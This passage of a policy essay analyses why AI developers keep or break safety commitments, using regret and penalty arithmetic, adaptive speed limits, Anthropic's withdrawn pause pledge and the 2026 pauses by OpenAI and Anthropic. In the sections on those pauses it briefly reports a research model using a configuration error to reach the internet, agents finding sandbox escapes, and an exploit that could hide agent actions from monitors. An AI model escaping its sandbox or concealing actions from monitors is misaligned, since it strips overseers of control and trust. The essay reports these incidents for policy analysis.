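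The developer should still start with one of its existing plans, because even a poor fit may give it more time. In the earlier example of simultaneous theft and misuse, a developer that had prepared only the securing and halting plans would start with securing, because its regret is lower (25, versus 30 for halting). It could then add actions from other plans, such as notifying the authorities, if it has the contacts and staff to carry them out.

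The developer should also decide beforehand who will write a new plan and how soon. For example, a small group might have 48 hours to propose one, and the stopgap would stay in force until the safety committee approves the new plan. The group should also record which assumption failed and add the new case to the table of scenarios, so that the developer doesn't have to improvise if it happens again.

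A developer might also come to believe that following its plan would make matters worse. Painter imagined one that thought AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe were already widely available, and that stopping its own work would only increase the danger. Early proposals for safety policies included an escape clause for this case. The developer could continue, but it would have to notify the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable, call for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own limits because others had, and wanted the companies' obligations in that situation spelled out in much more detail.

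## Making the commitment hold

A developer may write a good plan, judge the threat correctly and still decide not to carry the plan out, usually because a rival is close behind. This can happen even if the developer foresaw that pressure when it wrote the plan. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to follow when the time comes.

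### Why developers break good promises

Suppose a developer is considering a promise to halt if its next model proves dangerous. In this invented example, halting leads to a loss of 20 if the nearest rival is far behind and 50 if the rival is close, because a close rival would take the lead and release something similar. Continuing with the dangerous model leads to a loss of 40 either way.

The developer could promise to halt in every case, or only if the rival is far behind. The second promise gives the rival more reason to hurry, although it seems to demand less of the developer. If the rival is sure the developer will halt, there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is close when the danger appears. That chance rises to 80 percent if the rival expects the developer to continue whenever the race is tight.

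| Promise | Expected cost if the rival believes it |
|---|---|
| Halt in every case | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 |
| Halt only if the rival is far behind | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36 |

The firm promise is better by 10. But if the rival turns out to be close anyway, the developer saves 10 by breaking the promise. A rival that understands this will not believe the promise, so it will hurry, and the developer's expected loss will be 36.

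Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain may announce that it will not build flood defenses there. People expect the government to protect any houses already there, so they build on the plain, and the government then builds the defenses. It would do better with a rule it could not abandon than by choosing the best policy each time. Thomas Schelling had described the remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People can gain by visibly removing their own options, as when an army burns the bridge behind it to convince the enemy that it will not retreat.

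A penalty can do the same for the developer. With a penalty of 12 for breaking the promise, the developer would lose 52 by continuing beside a close rival and 50 by halting, so it would halt. The rival would believe the promise, and the developer would never incur the penalty. This works only if the penalty exceeds what the developer would gain by breaking its promise, and if the developer cannot cancel it.

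### A speed limit that needs no promise

Another solution is a rule that its maker never wants to break. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for such a rule that a regulator could impose on a firm whose technology may turn out good or bad for society. The firm decides how far to scale the technology in each period and can never scale it back. Both scaling up and waiting can reveal whether the technology is harmful. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but gives less weight to harm, or more to gains, than society does.

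The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, so it chooses the rule with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\text{rule}}\;\min_{\substack{\text{firm's learning,}\\ \text{firm's preferences}}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^{t-1}\,v(\theta,\ell_t)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the scale the firm chooses in period $t$, $\theta$ indicates whether the technology is good or bad, $v$ is society's gain or loss, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight.

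The solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator limits the technology's scale to the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the firm may choose any scale up to that limit. The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm can operate a technology at scale 0, 1 or 2 in each of two equally weighted periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is bad. In each period, every unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 3 if it is bad. Operating at scale 1 or 2 in the first period reveals which it is. The firm receives all the gains but bears only a third of the losses.

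| Scale in the first period | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | **1.2** | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | **2.4** |

The firm would go straight to 2, so the regulator sets a limit of 1. If the technology proves good, the regulator raises the limit to 2, and if it proves bad, the limit stays at 1. The regulator will still want to follow this plan once it learns which is true, so it doesn't have to bind itself. A permanent limit of 1 would be worth only 0.4 to society, and the regulator would want to lift it as soon as good news arrived.

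Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model has a better worst case than the limit, even taxes that depend on everything the firm has done. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the limit works as well as direct control of the technology, which is the best the regulator could do. If a better-informed firm goes more slowly than the limit allows, society benefits too, because the firm is less cautious than society.

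Their second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales. Of all the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that after any sequence of events, no replacement rule would do at least as well in every case the regulator considers possible and better in some.

Other rules can fail this test in three ways. The firm may stop or continue only to influence the regulator's next decision. For example, a developer might rush a model to customers before a review. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the cases that justified the rule. Or the technology may have advanced so far that the regulator no longer gains from enforcing the rule.

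*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why the limit has to be a hard one. When disasters are rare and extreme, each quiet month makes a firm slightly more confident. The firm may stay just confident enough to continue, even though society would stop if it were only that confident. The resulting losses can be unlimited under a steady tax on development. A developer that loosens its triggers after every quiet month has the same weakness.

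These theorems assume a regulator that can impose an infinite penalty on the firm for exceeding the limit, though the regulator doesn't need to bind its own future decisions. The model also includes only one firm. In the earlier example, the temptation came from a rival, and a limit on one developer would not slow the other.

A developer acting alone can still use the same kind of rule. A safety committee could set a limit for the next training run only and say what evidence would lead it to raise that limit, so that nobody has to honor a promise made years earlier about a model that didn't yet exist. For the limit to constrain the firm, the committee would need its own access to test results, control over computing power, members whom the managers cannot replace, and more concern than the managers have about harm to outsiders.

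### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. The promise was never complete. In January 2025, Pistillo pointed out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that Anthropic had not yet defined its highest capability thresholds, so nobody could say when the strictest requirements would apply. Mengesha notes that Anthropic also allowed itself to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, which he calls a relaxation of commitments.

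Version 3.0 went much further. In terms of the example, its commitments about competitors replaced a promise to halt in every case with one to halt mainly if the rival is far behind.

Anthropic's main reason is that a lone pause lets the least careful developers set the pace, which is a good reason if the promise doesn't affect rivals. Suppose the rival in the example has an 80 percent chance of being close whatever the developer promises. The expected loss from the firm promise is then $0.2\times20+0.8\times50=44$, which is worse than 36. The firm promise is worth making only if it reduces the chance of a close rival to below about 53 percent.

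Anthropic assumes in its own strategy that it influences rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. But rivals may copy a practice that helps them hire and still ignore one that would lose them the lead. If so, the Race to the Top gives little reason to expect restraint when it would most harm a company's competitive position.

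Some critics conclude from the withdrawal that safety researchers spent years on company policies that never produced a pause, and should have pressed governments to slow AI development directly, for example through liability for harm or a moratorium on data centers. Defenders reply that calls for an immediate pause achieved even less. They credit if-then commitments with establishing the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards, which later appeared in laws. That practice is valuable, but a company can follow it without ever pausing development.

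### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. If a published plan had required them to stop, this would be evidence that developers follow such plans.

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued in the meantime.

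OpenAI mentioned no rule that required these steps. It said it needed to go beyond its existing Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it insisted the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The restrictions on its Astra models were more plausibly planned. The framework already required safeguards during the development of any model with Critical capability, and OpenAI applied its strictest security once it decided in August that Astra might have that capability.

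In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. By then OpenAI had a written rule for responding to alerts. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, and if staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity that triggered it. The pause in training covered more than that activity, so OpenAI again went beyond its rule.

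That summer, Anthropic also halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. None of the thresholds in its policy specifically covers cyberattacks, so the policy did not clearly require either step.

The most deliberate pause came later, when Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei announced this on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the weights. He also said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore probably lacked the clear lead that would have obliged it to delay.

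| Pause | Did a published plan require it? | What ended it, or will end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs with code or internet tools | OpenAI cited none | Each type of work resumed once OpenAI judged it safe |
| OpenAI, summer: two weeks of reinforcement learning | OpenAI cited none | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August: Astra work below the new security standard | Partly | A move to more secure systems |
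| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1: its most capable models | Only for the activity that raised the alarm | Repairs after its own agents tested the barriers |
| Anthropic, summer: riskier training environments | Not clearly | Anthropic's decision |
| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining | Probably not | Anthropic's judgment that security and alignment are good enough |

The developers mostly improvised, and they decided for themselves when to resume. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI gives some evidence for its October decision to resume. It says its agents had found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, but none that was trivial to exploit while hiding from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators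 METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

These pauses count against the simplest prediction from time inconsistency, that a company will never stop while rivals are close. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to and it was apparently under no obligation. But nobody can tell whether either company would have accepted six months. The anonymous Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic kept selling its current products and released two new models on November 9. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has since also paused the general release of new frontier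 models, which will be a harder test if it lasts.

### Ways to bind a developer

A developer can make retreat harder in several ways, and each leaves some room for it.

| Method | What it adds | How the developer can still retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Outsiders can compare the plan with what happened | Rewrite the plan |
| Approval by a board or outside body | Somebody else must agree before the developer loosens the plan | Appoint agreeable members |
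| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company can see whether it acts | Ignore them, if they can only report |
| Audits | Independent checks at set times | Change course between audits |
| Plans conditional on rivals | A smaller loss from acting | Claim that the rivals haven't met the condition |
| A bond | A financial loss for failing to act | Dispute the trigger, or pay |
| Law | Fines, or an official order to stop | Follow the wording but not the purpose |

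#### Publication and inspection

Publication helps only if outsiders can tell whether the developer has met the trigger. Pistillo reports complaints that reasonable people can disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. He cites the British government's advice to define thresholds through observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would reach the same answer.

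Even a precisely worded commitment doesn't show outsiders what a company does internally. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The delay has some outside support, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which gave outsiders a better reason to believe this pause than any safety policy did.

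Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices. An evaluator who can attend meetings and read logs could confirm when a run started and who approved it. The evaluator could embarrass a company that broke its promise, but could not prevent the company from breaking it.

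#### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that will halt only if its rivals do risks less, but may never have to act. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic offer of this kind as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. According to Scientific American, Anthropic planned to bring governments, researchers and competitors together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

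Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a more demanding sequence on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The developer or country that moves first bears the burden of the delay but shows its rivals that it is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland also disagrees with him about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so a promise by American companies alone would not be enough.

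#### Law

A law can apply the same penalty to every developer it covers, which also reduces each one's fear that the others will carry on. Existing laws mostly enforce plans that the developers write themselves. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. In the European Union, the draft code of practice that Pistillo describes required signatories to adopt a safety framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office. The final code of July 2025 kept the framework requirement. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way.

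If a law punishes a developer for breaking its own plan but doesn't say what the plan must contain, a cautious lawyer will recommend a vague one. Regulators therefore need some power over the contents.

Amodei now asks for such power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and of automated AI research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes his November proposals, which would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or lacked safeguards to match its abilities. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. This resembles an adaptive speed limit,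 because the regulator can change it as it learns more.

Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own. UNN attributes the difference of 46 to 76 days to competitive pressure. If that is right, the difference roughly measures how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. But a company can also ask for a strict law because it expects the law not to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's demand that federal rules let states go further and keep companies liable for harm. He considers liability vital but insufficient, because a company's incentives still differ from society's.

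### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Developers may fail to act together because none knows what the others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players can avoid a shared disaster only if their combined contributions are large enough. When players don't know how much is needed or how bad the disaster would be, contributions collapse, even among those who prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back.

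His remedy is a *Scenario Response Registry*, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans for each scenario, stating the trigger, the action and the resources they had set aside. The authority would date the plans, compare them, and point out gaps and overlaps. It could publish the scenarios but show the responses only to those who needed them.

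If two developers each plan to halt if the other halts first, neither plan will take effect, even though both sound cooperative. A registry would reveal this deadlock before a crisis, and the authority could suggest that both halt at noon on the day after an agreed test result. The registry could also reveal that a developer's plan for stolen weights relies on a cloud company that has made no commitment to help.

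Mengesha thinks that such transparency might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments. He also suggests rewarding good plans, for example with access to public computing power or government contracts, and requiring bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The bond, which is the penalty from the first example, would have to be very large to outweigh a lead in AI. Companies could also avoid forfeiting it by choosing triggers they never expected to meet, so the panel would have to judge the triggers as well as the promises.

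Nobody has tried the registry with AI developers. Mengesha draws on other fields, such as the international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. He also explains that developers might resist because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and because a written trigger takes discretion away from managers. A developer that joined alone would expose its plans and learn nothing about anyone else's, so the authority may have to make filing compulsory or reward the first to join.

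### When the promise turns out to be wrong

A binding plan can force a developer to do harm if nobody foresaw the threat. A complete halt, for instance, also stops research on the dangerous model's alignment and on defenses against it. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem in August, when its stricter rules left many Astra workloads paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

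Exceptions solve this problem but also give the developer a way to back out of its commitment. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Binding itself saves the developer 10 when the threat is the kind it planned for. Suppose that under an unforeseen threat, a rigid halt would cost 40 more than free choice. If $q$ is the chance of an unforeseen threat, binding is worthwhile when

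$$10(1-q)>40q,$$

that is, when $q$ is below 20 percent. A developer that knows little about future threats should therefore be wary of binding itself to a specific action years ahead. The case for a promise about the next few months is much better.

The earlier rule that managers may tighten a plan on their own but need approval to loosen it also helps here, especially if the approval has to come from outsiders. If the plan was too strict, the developer would lose the time it took to convince them. The outsiders should have to answer by a fixed date, and they need enough technical knowledge to recognize a real exception. The rule doesn't help when the stricter action is the dangerous one, for example if a halt would disable a defensive system that hospitals depend on. The developer should add such cases to the table of scenarios before making any promise.

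Another safeguard is to compare each new version of a plan with the old ones. Managers could ask what they would have promised several years ago if told about today's models. If they would have promised to stop, they should have to explain what they have learned since. Better evidence is a good reason to change a threshold, but a rival catching up is not, because the threshold was meant to hold under that pressure.

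### Several small promises or one large one

Several graded plans may be easier to keep than one drastic promise. Suppose the developer in the first example can also slow down, with a loss of 38 if the rival is close and 25 if it is far behind. It would then halt if the rival is far behind, with a loss of 20, and slow down if the rival is close, because continuing would bring a loss of 40. The developer would prefer these responses when the time comes, so it needs no penalty to make it follow the plan. Even if the rival hurries as much as before, the expected loss is $0.2\times20+0.8\times38=34.4$, compared with 36 if the developer can only halt or continue. The firm promise to halt would still be better, at 26, if the developer could make the rival believe it.

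If a developer would lose 42 by slowing down beside a close rival, it would be tempted to continue, but a penalty of just over 2 would stop it. Holding it to its promise to halt takes a penalty of more than 10. When a developer chooses its plan set, it should therefore calculate how much it would save by abandoning each plan, and not rely on plans for which that saving exceeds any penalty it would face.

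In a graded plan, each extra threshold is something else to argue about, and a company can retreat in small steps without attracting much attention. Breaking a promise to stop all training would be obvious, but few outsiders would notice if a company moved a model from the third level of safeguards to the second.

The record only weakly supports graded plans. Anthropic withdrew its broad promise to pause, while both companies accepted stops ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. This fits the idea that developers will accept small sacrifices more readily than large ones. But the companies mostly chose those stops at the time rather than in advance, so we can't tell from them whether a developer would keep a graded promise it had come to regret. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a better test because the company announced its length in advance. An embedded evaluator could record whether Anthropic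 waits the full 14 days the next time a rival releases a stronger model.
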